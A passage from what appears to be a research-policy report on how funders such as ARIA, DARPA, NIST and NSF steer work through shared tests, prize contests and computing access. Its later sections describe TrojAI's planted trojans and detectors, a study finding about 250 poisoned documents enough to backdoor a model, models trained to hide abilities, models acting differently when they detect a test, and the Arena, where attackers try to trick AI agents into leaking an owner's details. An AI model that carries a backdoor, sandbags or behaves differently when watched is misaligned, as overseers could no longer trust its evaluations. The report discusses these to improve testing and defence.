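Some systems have a quantity that keeps falling until they settle, such as the total energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, which friction reduces until the marble rests at the bottom. If such a quantity exists for a grid and its controller, the grid will tend to return to balance after a disturbance, and nobody needs to trace every path it might take. An AI system can search for the quantity, and a much simpler program can check it. The tooling teams are still working on this, and Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems as the methods improve. But the program ends in late 2027, and ARIA has canceled the phase in which teams would have tried the original idea at scale. The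 most valuable thing the program could have found out was probably whether anyone can model a real grid or clinical trial well enough for the guarantee to be meaningful. That answer will now come later, if at all.

The kind of danger has changed as well. A verified firewall keeps an attacker using AI out of a power station, but it doesn't stop the station's own AI from making a decision that blacks out a city, which the gatekeeper was meant to prevent. Some of the original purpose survives in the work on containing AI agents, since a proof that an agent cannot leave its container holds regardless of what the agent intends. But ARIA has moved the program from its Mathematics for Safe AI funding area to Trust Everything, Everywhere, which also includes the agency's Scaling Trust contest. Ammann also says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, and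 that she is focusing on making society more resilient instead. She may be right about the politics, but her shift leaves fewer people working on a demonstration that could change them.

XAI shows the opposite risk, that the technology changes while a program's plan stays fixed. DARPA kept its teams' tasks and measures the same for four years and planned three rounds of evaluation, so it could see whether explanations were getting better. But the models the program studied mostly classified images or played games. ChatGPT came out about 18 months after the program's scheduled end, and a map of the pixels that influenced a decision is not much help with a system that writes pages of text. The finding that people need a routine for questioning an AI should stay useful for longer, because it is about how people use AI.

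ARIA's approach is probably better for a field that moves as fast as AI, but it makes success harder to judge, because a manager who can replace a goal can swap one that is going badly for an easier one. ARIA has reduced that risk by publicly explaining its reasons and leaving the original thesis online for anyone to compare with the new plan. The new plan has a dependence that the original tried to avoid, because how much AI can help Ammann's teams depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. Her open questions therefore include whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

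## Shared tests and prize competitions

In the first phase of DARPA's explainable AI program, each team chose its own test problem, so nobody could rank the methods. In a shared test, the funder sets the task and the score, publishes practice data, keeps the answers to the final test hidden, and posts every team's result. Researchers can use any method, but the funder decides what counts as an improvement.

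That decision can matter a great deal. In speech recognition, the standard score is the word error rate:

*WER* = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker said. If a traveler says "fly to Boston on Tuesday morning" and the system writes "fly to Austin on Tuesday", it has replaced one word of six and dropped another, so its error rate is 33%. The wrong city matters much more to the traveler than the missing "morning", but the formula counts both errors equally, so a team competing on error rate has no reason to treat them differently.

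### Speech and translation after the funding freeze

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of American scientists, reviewed government-funded work on machine translation. It judged the results inadequate, even after human editors had corrected them. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the committee also thought software to help human translators deserved more development. But the government severely cut its funding for machine translation. In 1969 the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, criticized speech recognition research and compared the people doing it to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". DARPA ran one more speech program, which ended in the mid-1970s, and then largely stopped funding speech recognition for ten years.

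Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, restarted the funding in 1986. Pierce had complained that researchers built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite. To address this, Wayne gave every team the same recordings and had NIST, which had no stake in the outcome, do the scoring. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, but people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. The tests also let Wayne show his superiors a falling error rate.

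*More than Marketing?* (2024) describes how this frequent scoring allowed "hill climbing," in which a researcher made a small change and kept it only if the score improved. Shared data also made it cheaper to enter the field, since newcomers didn't have to collect thousands of recordings first. Many groups took part without DARPA money, so the agency also influenced researchers it didn't fund.

As error rates fell, DARPA moved the teams on to harder speech. The early tests used sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Recorded telephone conversations were much more difficult, and in the mid-1990s good systems still got more than 40% of the words wrong. By 2000 the best were below 20%, and in 2016 Microsoft reported 5.9%, about the same as professional transcribers. Much of the later improvement came from companies and neural networks.

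The tests also changed how people worked on language. Most earlier systems relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. Statistical systems instead learn from large collections of speech or text which words are likely to go together, and they kept scoring better. The research blog Earning My Turns (2008) finds it ironic that Pierce's committee expected progress to come from detailed theories of grammar, since statistical translation draws on communication theory, which Pierce knew well. Twenty years later, steady gains in speech recognition persuaded DARPA to pay for statistical translation. Organisers soon set up similar contests for extracting facts from messages, searching text and working out which meaning of a word a writer intended, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

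DARPA didn't invent the statistical approach, which Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was already using. That group also helped develop the shared test in the mid-1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA contributed enough authority and money to make such tests the norm in AI research. The European Commission considered American-style contests in the mid-1990s but rejected them after looking at the cost, according to *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)*, which suggests that tying money to scores made American researchers "willing to pursue any methods that are effective". Europe is a poor control group for the effect of these contests, though, because European researchers read the same papers and could use much of the same data.

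The change almost certainly lasted. Shared tests are now routine across machine learning, and by 2017 companies were fully funding a major annual speech workshop that the government had long supported.

Relying on shared tests also had drawbacks. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with senior people in the field, who remembered DARPA's earlier funding as "patient money" with no required deliverables. One said that the agency's attitude after 2001, under Tony Tether, was "show me the metrics". Others regretted the loss of ideas that did badly at first, which included neural networks until about 2011. Slow computers also held neural networks back, and once the networks began winning shared tests by wide margins, they convinced sceptics faster than any argument could have. Scores probably made the field slower to fund ideas that looked unpromising and quicker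 to adopt them once they worked.

### What TREC was worth

NIST applied the method to searching text in 1992. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, had built a large collection of documents for a DARPA program and persuaded the agency to let everyone use it. Until then, the largest collection in common use held about 12,000 documents. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) offered about 750,000, along with queries and human judgments of which documents were relevant to each.

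One score used at TREC, average precision, rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top of its list. The scorer works out what fraction of the list so far is relevant at each relevant document, then averages those fractions. If three documents are relevant and a system ranks them first, third and fifth, its score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.76, compared with 1 for a perfect list.

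In 2008, NIST hired the research institute RTI to estimate TREC's economic return. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated that TREC cost NIST and its partners $29 million between 1991 and 2009, and that researchers gained $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent. The lower figure counts only the people who answered the survey, and the higher one extends their answers to similar organisations. Neither includes the time that web users saved. Rowe and colleagues estimated that people in 2009 could find what they wanted in about half the time it took in 1999, and attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC.

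These figures depend on asking people what TREC was worth to them. The 93 American respondents were mostly its users, and 83% had attended one of its workshops, so they were likely to think well of it. They also couldn't observe what would have happened without TREC. The web search estimate is especially doubtful. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, praised TREC for reviving the field, but he told Rowe and colleagues that its collections had not kept up with the size of the web, so it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s on, a period that covers most of the decade in question.

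The evidence is firmer that TREC changed what researchers did. Three-quarters of the respondents had published papers using its data, and 47% had used the data for tasks that TREC never set. NIST points out in a presentation on challenge problems that anyone can download the collections, so they reach far more people than enter the contest. Of the 61 academics who answered, 67% believed that TREC had led more students to take degrees in the subject. If they are right, TREC attracted students, who have the least to lose by choosing a new field.

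### Encryption contests

When NIST chooses an encryption method, it publishes the candidates and invites anyone to attack them. Error rates are no use for this choice, because a method can work perfectly for years before somebody finds a way to break it.

NIST first did this for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced a government standard from the 1970s. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked cryptographers to help analyse them (NIST, 2001). Outsiders found weaknesses in several. NIST chose five finalists and then selected Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published the standard in November 2001, and by 2020 it had validated more than 5,700 products and programs that use it, according to NIST's *AES Overview*. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021), an insider's account, describes a cooperative effort by government,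 industry and universities. NIST offered no prize money, but designers competed to have their algorithm used worldwide, and their rivals gained a reputation by breaking it.

The second big contest concerns quantum computers. A large enough one could break the public-key methods that let two strangers set up a secure connection online, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements. Alagic, Apon and colleagues (2022), in *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, give the numbers at each stage:

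| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | First round | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
| July 2022 | Chosen as standards | 4 |

NIST also kept four others for more study. In these choices it gave the most weight to security, then to speed and size, and then to practical matters such as how easily programmers could implement a method safely.

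Two of the breaks came very late. In early 2022, Ward Beullens showed that the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, could be broken in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE got further in the contest. NIST advanced it to a fourth round, and a few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. By then, researchers had had nearly five years to attack SIKE. The contest worked, in that both methods failed before NIST had made them standards. But the case also shows that several rounds of public scrutiny can prove little about a method that only a small group of specialists understands.

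NIST reopened the signature contest in September 2022 to find alternatives to structured lattices, the family of mathematical problems on which two of its three chosen signature methods depend (Quantum Computing Report, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*). *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) listed 14 survivors. Nine remain, and NIST expects the current round to take about two years (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). Four of the nine belong to the same mathematical family as Rainbow, and a fifth, SQIsign, uses the same branch of mathematics as SIKE. The breaks might have driven people out of both areas, but NIST gave them a reason to stay by asking for variety.

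It is harder to say how many cryptographers would have worked on these problems anyway. Progress towards quantum computers had already stimulated research, and other funders paid most of the entrants' salaries. NIST's main contribution was probably to set a deadline and common requirements, and to give specialists a reason to spend months trying to break each other's designs, since few journals reward failed attempts.

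### Driverless cars and software repair

Prize competitions add money to a shared test, but only the winners receive it. DARPA's most famous prizes were for driverless cars. Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015, and DARPA hoped a race would attract people its contracts had missed.

| Year | Course | First prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
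| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | Nobody finished; the best vehicle went about 7 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | Five vehicles finished; Stanford won |
| 2007 | 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, with traffic | $2 million | Six vehicles finished; Carnegie Mellon won |

The improvement between the first two races took only 19 months. Teams had seen where the others got stuck, and many came back with better vehicles. The $2 million prize bought a lot of effort in 2005, when 195 teams applied. That is about $10,000 per team, which would barely cover the sensors. People entered for publicity, for fun, or because a sponsor or university was paying. In 2007 DARPA relied less on the prize and gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance.

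The people and tools outlasted the races. In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader at Carnegie Mellon. The project later became Waymo. David Hall, whose company made loudspeakers, entered the early races and then developed a spinning laser sensor that five of the six finishers carried in 2007. Some of this would have happened without DARPA's prizes, since Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s with the agency's earlier grants. The races steered engineers towards driverless vehicles very effectively, but those engineers went on to build taxis, and the military fell far short of the goal that had prompted the races.

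DARPA used a similar format for computer security in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs so that it knew the right answers. Systems earned points by proving that a flaw existed and supplying a working repair. Seven teams won $2 million each at the 2024 semifinal. In the August 2025 final, Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won $4 million, and the security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million.

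Together, the finalists found 54 planted flaws, or 86% of the total, compared with 37% at the semifinal, and they repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. But the finalists' systems relied on language models from AI companies, and those models improved a great deal in the year between the two events, so the gain was not all due to the contest. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open-source software and set aside another $1.4 million for teams to fit them into software that hospitals, utilities and similar services rely on. That is far less than the $29.5 million in prizes, but it pays for work that a contest gives teams no reason to do.

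### Do prizes attract newcomers?

The best historical evidence comes from farm machinery. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939, and found that they greatly increased the number of entrants and improved the quality of patents. The effect was also strong in periods when the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, which are a better test than most because the society wasn't just choosing technologies that were already doing well. The gains did not come only from inventors switching from other work, and medals had a larger effect than money.

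Newcomers can also do well. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with cash rewards. People were more likely to win if their expertise was further from the problem's field. Companies tend to post problems that their own experts have failed to solve, and an outsider's different approach is most useful on those. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Alnor's finding that teams with long experience in a topic write the most cited papers.

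Myers's work on switching costs suggests another limit of prizes. A grant pays a scientist to learn a new field, but prize entrants cover that cost themselves, and most win nothing. Prizes should therefore attract outsiders mainly when entry is inexpensive and a newcomer can quickly tell whether an idea works. Writing a program that looks for flaws fits these conditions better than running a primate trial.

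### ARIA's arena for AI agents

ARIA plans to test AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, in a continuing contest. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme aims to let agents from different owners negotiate and trade safely. In the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA leaves alignment to industry and bets that it can make progress on secure cooperation even with "misaligned" agents. It compares this to enforcing a contract, which works between parties who don't trust each other.

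The contest site, the Arena, will be a physical place in Britain where agents run small businesses, make payments, operate machines and sell real products while other teams try to make them fail. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which sought a partner to build it, set aside £10 million and proposed two scores, utility (how well an agent completes its tasks) and security (how well it respects its owner's rules). ARIA wants to plot both on one graph, so that an agent can't appear successful by doing well on only one. An agent that never talks to anyone leaks no secrets but is useless, while one that agrees to everything may be helpful until somebody tricks it into sending its owner's bank details.

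The attackers are the most promising part of the design. They earn rewards only for making other agents break their rules, so the test gets harder as the agents improve, much as in the encryption contests. ARIA also intends to add or retire challenges every quarter. Its tentative plan was to launch in October 2026 and award £250,000 in prizes each quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season. *Scaling Trust*, the programme's web page, now gives early 2027 for the launch.

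AISI has already run a contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and Gray Swan AI (2025) reported that AISI's US counterpart joined as a judge. That contest ranked attackers, while ARIA's would also reward people who build agents that withstand attack, which is more useful to a funder that wants better defenses. Teams may learn the Arena's particular rules and customers rather than security in general. ARIA proposes to measure how well agents do across different challenges, which should help if it gives that measure enough weight.

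### Chasing the score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Part of the reason is luck. Suppose 100 teams enter systems that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about 1.4 points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000)). The best of the 100 will usually score about 73.6% and look like an advance, although it is no better than the rest. This happens in practice. *Position* (2026) cites research showing that the choice of test set often determines which method wins, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement.

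A new hidden test each year, like NIST's, exposes lucky winners, but it does less to limit how tests affect what people choose to study. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work by the sociologists of science Bernard Koch and David Peterson, who observe that several approaches to machine learning faded quickly after about 2014. They attribute this partly to tests that reward accuracy alone, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing power. If a researcher can publish well only by beating the record, they argue, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

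Alignment research has no score that would be safe to optimize for. Counting the harmful requests a model refuses would favor a model that refuses everything. Asking a model about its principles fails too, as the Arcadia Impact experiment with trading ships showed. Testing behavior directly is better, but the results can be unreliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested, a problem the ELLIS Institute's team is studying.

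A rough alignment score might still attract newcomers and help a funder drop methods that don't work. The word error rate was crude too, and it revived speech recognition research after the field had lost its funders' trust. But a speech recogniser couldn't detect when NIST was testing it, so its score on fresh recordings fairly indicated how it would perform elsewhere. An AI model might detect a test and behave differently, so its alignment score would be a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and companies might advertise a high one. A funder would do better to set narrow tests of parts of the problem and replace them often.

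### Testing the tests

Evaluation research has clearer targets, because a funder can plant a flaw in a model and see which methods find it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, did this in its TrojAI program, which began in 2020. A trojan is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could train a car's software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it has a yellow sticker on it. The software would still pass ordinary tests, because they don't include the sticker.

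NIST built 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with trojans. Teams submitted detection software, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. The main score eventually became the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

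The program produced useful detectors and a frank account of how a test can mislead. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that teams put much of their effort into tuning for each round and that detectors often failed on other kinds of AI. In one round on language models, the best detector from each of four teams got a perfect score of 1. When the evaluators tried these detectors on 12 models whose trojans fired less reliably, at least one scored at roughly the level of guessing. The drop was smaller in an earlier round on question answering, where the typical detector lost less than 0.05.

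Detection scores also depended on how NIST had planted the trojans. In one experiment, evaluators trained a simple classifier to recognise a trojan at work from a language model's internal activity. It scored 0.998 on average when the planted response always came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. Detectors also flagged some clean models because they had accidental weaknesses that looked just like trojans, so it wasn't always clear that NIST had labelled the models correctly.

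TrojAI attracted fewer outsiders than IARPA had hoped, though researchers elsewhere used its data. Entry was harder than in the speech contests because teams had to package research software to run unattended on a government computer. A funder copying the idea could reduce that burden by letting newcomers submit a written procedure or a set of questions for its own engineers to run.

In a public test of AI evaluations, an agency could take 200 copies of a model and train 100 of them to hide an ability, for example by deliberately giving wrong answers to chemistry questions. Each team would submit an evaluation meant to identify the altered copies. The agency would run every evaluation several times and publish how often it catches the altered copies, how often it wrongly flags the others, and how much its results vary between runs.

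The contest should include many more honest models than altered ones, or at least publish results recalculated for a realistic share of dishonest models, because false accusations make up more of an evaluation's flags when dishonest models are rare. If the winner flags 80 of the 100 altered copies and 10 of the 100 honest ones, 89% of its flags are right. But if only 2% of real models hide an ability, then among 1,000 models the same evaluation would flag 16 of the 20 that do and 98 of the 980 that don't, and just 14% of its flags would be right. An institute that tests unreleased models would soon stop trusting the evaluation.

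The agency could pay other groups to plant flaws, and reward them for any that the evaluations missed, so that teams don't tailor their methods to one way of planting flaws. These groups would play the role that attackers played in the encryption contests, and the test would keep changing. But each round would require building new models, and making them large enough would be difficult. One of TrojAI's language-model rounds had only 12 models for practice and 12 for the test, and the largest model in the whole program had nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Leading models are far larger, and few academic groups have the computing power to alter even one of them.

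## Access to computing power

A public funder can give academic groups the computing power they lack, and this steers research in two ways. The machine determines which experiments are possible, and the rules for sharing it determine whose experiments run. Machine time also gives a researcher less freedom than money, because nobody can pay a student in GPU-hours. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI calculations, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour.)

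### Chips, supercomputers and a network

In the 1970s, university researchers usually had no way to get a computer chip they had designed made. Carver Mead's design course at Caltech first showed that students would use a chip-making service if they had one, according to the Good Science Project. DARPA opened such a service, MOSIS, in January 1981. According to All About Circuits, MOSIS put many customers' designs on one silicon wafer, which made a job that had cost tens of thousands of dollars affordable for a research group. Researchers sent in their designs over DARPA's computer network. They waited four to ten weeks for the chips, according to DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service*.

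In the year to June 1985, the chip-making service MOSIS made chips from 1,706 designs. DARPA and NSF then extended it to universities that taught chip design. A service that makes only chips draws people towards chip design, however its managers judge each proposal. This effect continued after the subsidy ended. According to USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005), DARPA and NSF stopped paying for student chips in 1996, but MOSIS kept making them in the empty space on paying customers' wafers, and its staff absorbed a week or two of extra work per run. It is unknown how many of those students would have found another way to get a chip made.

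NSF's supercomputer centers began with a similar shortage. In the early 1980s, the Illinois astrophysicist Larry Smarr was traveling to Munich to use an American-built supercomputer. In 1985 NSF agreed to fund centers at Cornell, Illinois, Princeton and San Diego, and soon added one in Pittsburgh. Scientists applied for time and other scientists reviewed the requests, so the centers partly followed demand. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) reports that biologists' use of NSF machines rose by 10% between 2011 and 2017, while use by mathematicians and physical scientists fell by the same amount.

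NSF also needed a network to connect the centers, and its choices for NSFNET, as the network was called, had larger consequences than the machines. Dennis Jennings, who ran the project in 1985, required TCP/IP, the rules for exchanging data that DARPA had paid researchers to develop. Computer companies were then selling products that used their own incompatible rules, and many governments favored an international alternative. To get NSF money for a connection, a university had to use TCP/IP and open the connection to every qualified person on campus.

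NSF's acceptable-use policy reserved the main network for research and education, so companies that wanted to carry commercial traffic had to build their own networks. In 1991 several of them began exchanging traffic directly, and private networks took over when NSF switched off its own in 1995. TCP/IP was already running on DARPA's network and might have become the standard anyway, so NSF probably made this happen sooner. It did so through a condition of access, without asking anyone to do research on networks.

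### Whether more computing changes the topic

The best historical evidence comes from the first campus computers. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) uses data on 2,200 installations at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970 to compare subjects that had relied heavily on calculation before 1945 with subjects at the same university that had not. After the first computer arrived, the calculation-heavy subjects gained about 15% more papers than the others in the physical sciences and 10% more in the social sciences. Simulations took up a growing share of research and empirical studies a shrinking one, although the number of empirical studies still rose. Comparing subjects within a university rules out the possibility that rich universities were growing faster, but a university keen on physics might still have bought a computer and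 hired physicists in the same year.

Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, come closer to an experiment. They studied 711 projects on supercomputers that NSF shared through its XSEDE program. Reviewers first judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. A formula then cut the awards to fit the supply. Similar projects could therefore get 60% or 100% of the time they needed, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter.

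A project that received ten percentage points more of the computing time it required produced about 15% more papers, on topics that other researchers studied about 5% less often. The researchers' most adventurous papers also went further from their own earlier work. This may be partly because a project that produces more papers is likely to include a more unusual one. But the average paper also moved towards less-studied topics, which the number of papers doesn't explain. Boudou and McKeon add that researchers may already have had these projects in mind, and that the extra time may only have let them do more of them.

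Targeted grants draw scientists towards a particular subject, while spare computing time seems to let them explore more widely. A funder that wants more AI safety research would therefore have to favour it in the rules for allocating computing time.

Within AI, a lack of computing power appears to push academics out of some subjects. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that, across the field's 25 largest topics, academic teams working without industry produce a smaller share of the papers on topics where computing power matters more. Academics have moved towards experiments that need less computing power and towards open models that companies have already trained. This is a correlation, and companies also hire researchers away from the topics that need the most computing power, which could partly explain the pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly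 Impact* (2026) concludes from citations to leading conference papers on language processing that more computing power does not guarantee a better paper.

### The American and British schemes

NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computers, data and models from government agencies, universities and more than 25 companies and nonprofits. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making the resource permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, one of its original centers, to run it. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. NSF puts total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the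 NAIRR Permanent*. No single project could use all of that, because it is spread across many providers.

NSF named safe, secure and trustworthy AI among the pilot's first priorities, and the permanent version's goals include AI interpretability, security and trust. The other priorities include cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing. At least one project is clearly evaluation research. Doctoral students at the University of Utah are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy.

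Britain's AI Research Resource is more concentrated. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The resource also includes Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips, and Zenith, a newer machine in Cambridge. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call for applications was oversubscribed. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which they must use within three months.

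The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered much more, with 8 million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Each applicant reviewed up to five other proposals, and officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, and the middle tier could get any hours left, with a partial lottery where there weren't enough. The leader of an academic project had to be a lecturer or above, and every team had to show that it had used GPUs before and needed more. These rules favor people who already do this kind of work.

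The call set six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. An alignment researcher could perhaps apply under the first, which covers new algorithms, but would compete with the people the call was written for. A one-week call in June 2025 didn't list safety either. However, the machine's 2023 grant terms, in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*, include "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" as a purpose, alongside general university research.

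Safety researchers seem to get access to Isambard-AI mainly through AISI, which the machine's operators listed separately from the research councils' schemes in their 2024 plans. Two of the ten projects that the University of Bristol showcases concern AI safety or security, and AISI took part in both. We can't estimate safety's share of the machine's total use from ten showcase projects. The university publishes the number of projects and users but doesn't break down computing hours by subject, and NSF did the same when it announced NAIRR's new center.

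The Alignment Project offers computing power more directly. Successful teams can receive cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and credits for using AI companies' models. UK AISI decides each package based on what the project needs. The fund's published total doesn't show how much of the support is computing.

### How many hours an experiment takes

One of the two safety projects on Isambard-AI was a fairly large alignment experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models behave badly partly because they have read many stories about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters almost from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. When about 1% of the text described AI systems acting well under pressure, the model chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained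 on ordinary text. After the usual later training, the rates were 9% and 34%. The models were choosing between two options in a multiple-choice test, and their choices may differ from what they would do with real tools.

Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are similar to the chips in Isambard-AI. The main comparison had four versions, but the team started one from an existing model, so the experiment needed about 60,000 GPU-hours.

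An evaluation experiment can need much less computing time. Suppose a team gives a programming assistant 200 code-repair tasks and runs each one ten times. If each attempt uses eight GPUs for six minutes, the whole test takes 2,000 × 8 × 0.1 = 1,600 GPU-hours. Testing five models would take 8,000 GPU-hours, which just fits within a newcomer's award.

| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Evaluating one model, as above | 1,600 |
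| British award for newcomers | up to 10,000 |
| One training run by Tice and colleagues | 20,000 |
| Their main experiment | 60,000 |
| Largest award in the 2026 British call | 1.4 million |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year without a break | 48 million |
| Training Grok 4 | 246 million |

The last figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, for the model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Isambard-AI would need about five years to do the same work. This year's leading models may well have used more computing power. Epoch AI also puts the cost at $490 million, or about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the experiment by Tice and colleagues would cost about $120,000, roughly a fifth of an average Alignment Project grant.

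A public machine therefore can't give academics as much computing power as the companies have, but it can easily cover most of the alignment and evaluation experiments that academics now attempt. If all 60 Alignment Project teams each ran an experiment as large as the one by Tice and colleagues, they would need 3.6 million GPU-hours in total, less than 8% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Britain could reserve that much for safety research without taking much computing time from fusion or medicine.

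Some results also reduce the computing power that later experiments need. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the helpful text only during the last tenth of training. Another group could start from an existing model and use about 2,000 GPU-hours for each version, if computing time is proportional to the amount of text.

### Hardware that dates

Public supercomputers fall behind quickly. Isambard-AI was the world's 11th most powerful supercomputer in November 2025, and *Node to Node*, a Bristol Centre for Supercomputing podcast marking the machine's first anniversary, ranks it 13th. OpenAI's computing power, by contrast, roughly quadrupled in 2025 to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is about 300 times the computing power of Isambard-AI.

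Earlier university supercomputers brought only brief gains when investment stopped. The University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness* describes a study by Amy Apon and colleagues, which found that institutions that had owned one of the world's 500 fastest machines won more NSF funding and published more than they had before. Funding and publications both fell after only two years at institutions that didn't keep investing. MOSIS lasted much longer, partly because it was a service. DARPA and NSF could offer newer manufacturing methods as factories introduced them, and researchers didn't have to care which factory made their chips.

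The British government has taken some account of this. It plans to spend £750 million on another machine, which will open in stages from early 2028, and to add a cloud service. The UK government's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which seeks a site for the machine, reserves £150 million for new kinds of chip designed to run trained models. Evaluation researchers would benefit most from these chips, because they mostly run models rather than train them. The ministry will decide who may use the machine and for what, whoever hosts it, so a later government could add safety to the priorities without buying anything.

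### Models matter as well as chips

Many safety questions concern the most capable models, but computing power alone doesn't let researchers study them fully, because companies keep the weights (the trained parameters) private. Model credits let researchers query a company's system, which is enough to measure how often it refuses a dangerous request or fails a repair job. They don't let researchers examine what happens inside the model while it answers, or retrain it to hide an ability and test whether an evaluation detects it. That work depends more on access to weights than on additional chips, and only the companies, or a government with an agreement like AISI's, can provide that access.

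The other safety project on Isambard-AI shows when chips are enough. AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, to find out how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training text to plant a hidden weakness. About 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes, though researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. Because the team trained models of several sizes and found that size barely mattered, there is some reason to expect the same of models too large for a university to train. Many alignment results aren't backed by a trend like this. For example, an experiment on a small model that can't tell it is being tested gives little evidence of whether a large model that can tell would behave differently.

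### Credits from the companies under study

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, and NAIRR offers researchers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This support is most likely to affect which models people study. A doctoral student with free credits for one company's model will write software for it, learn its quirks and publish about it, and will give less attention to a rival's model even if its faults are worse. Researchers may also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a company whose credits they hope to renew. Nobody has measured either effect in these schemes. Free credits may also lead to evaluations that nobody would otherwise have funded.

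A funder can weaken the tie by paying for the computing and letting researchers choose the supplier. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) did this for small companies, which could apply for up to £400,000 of credits to spend with one or more approved providers. When a company donates credits, the public funder can distribute them and keep the donor out of renewal decisions. If funders published who supplied each project's computing and which models the team studied, they would also learn whether the credits affect researchers' choice of subject.

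## Conditions attached to grants

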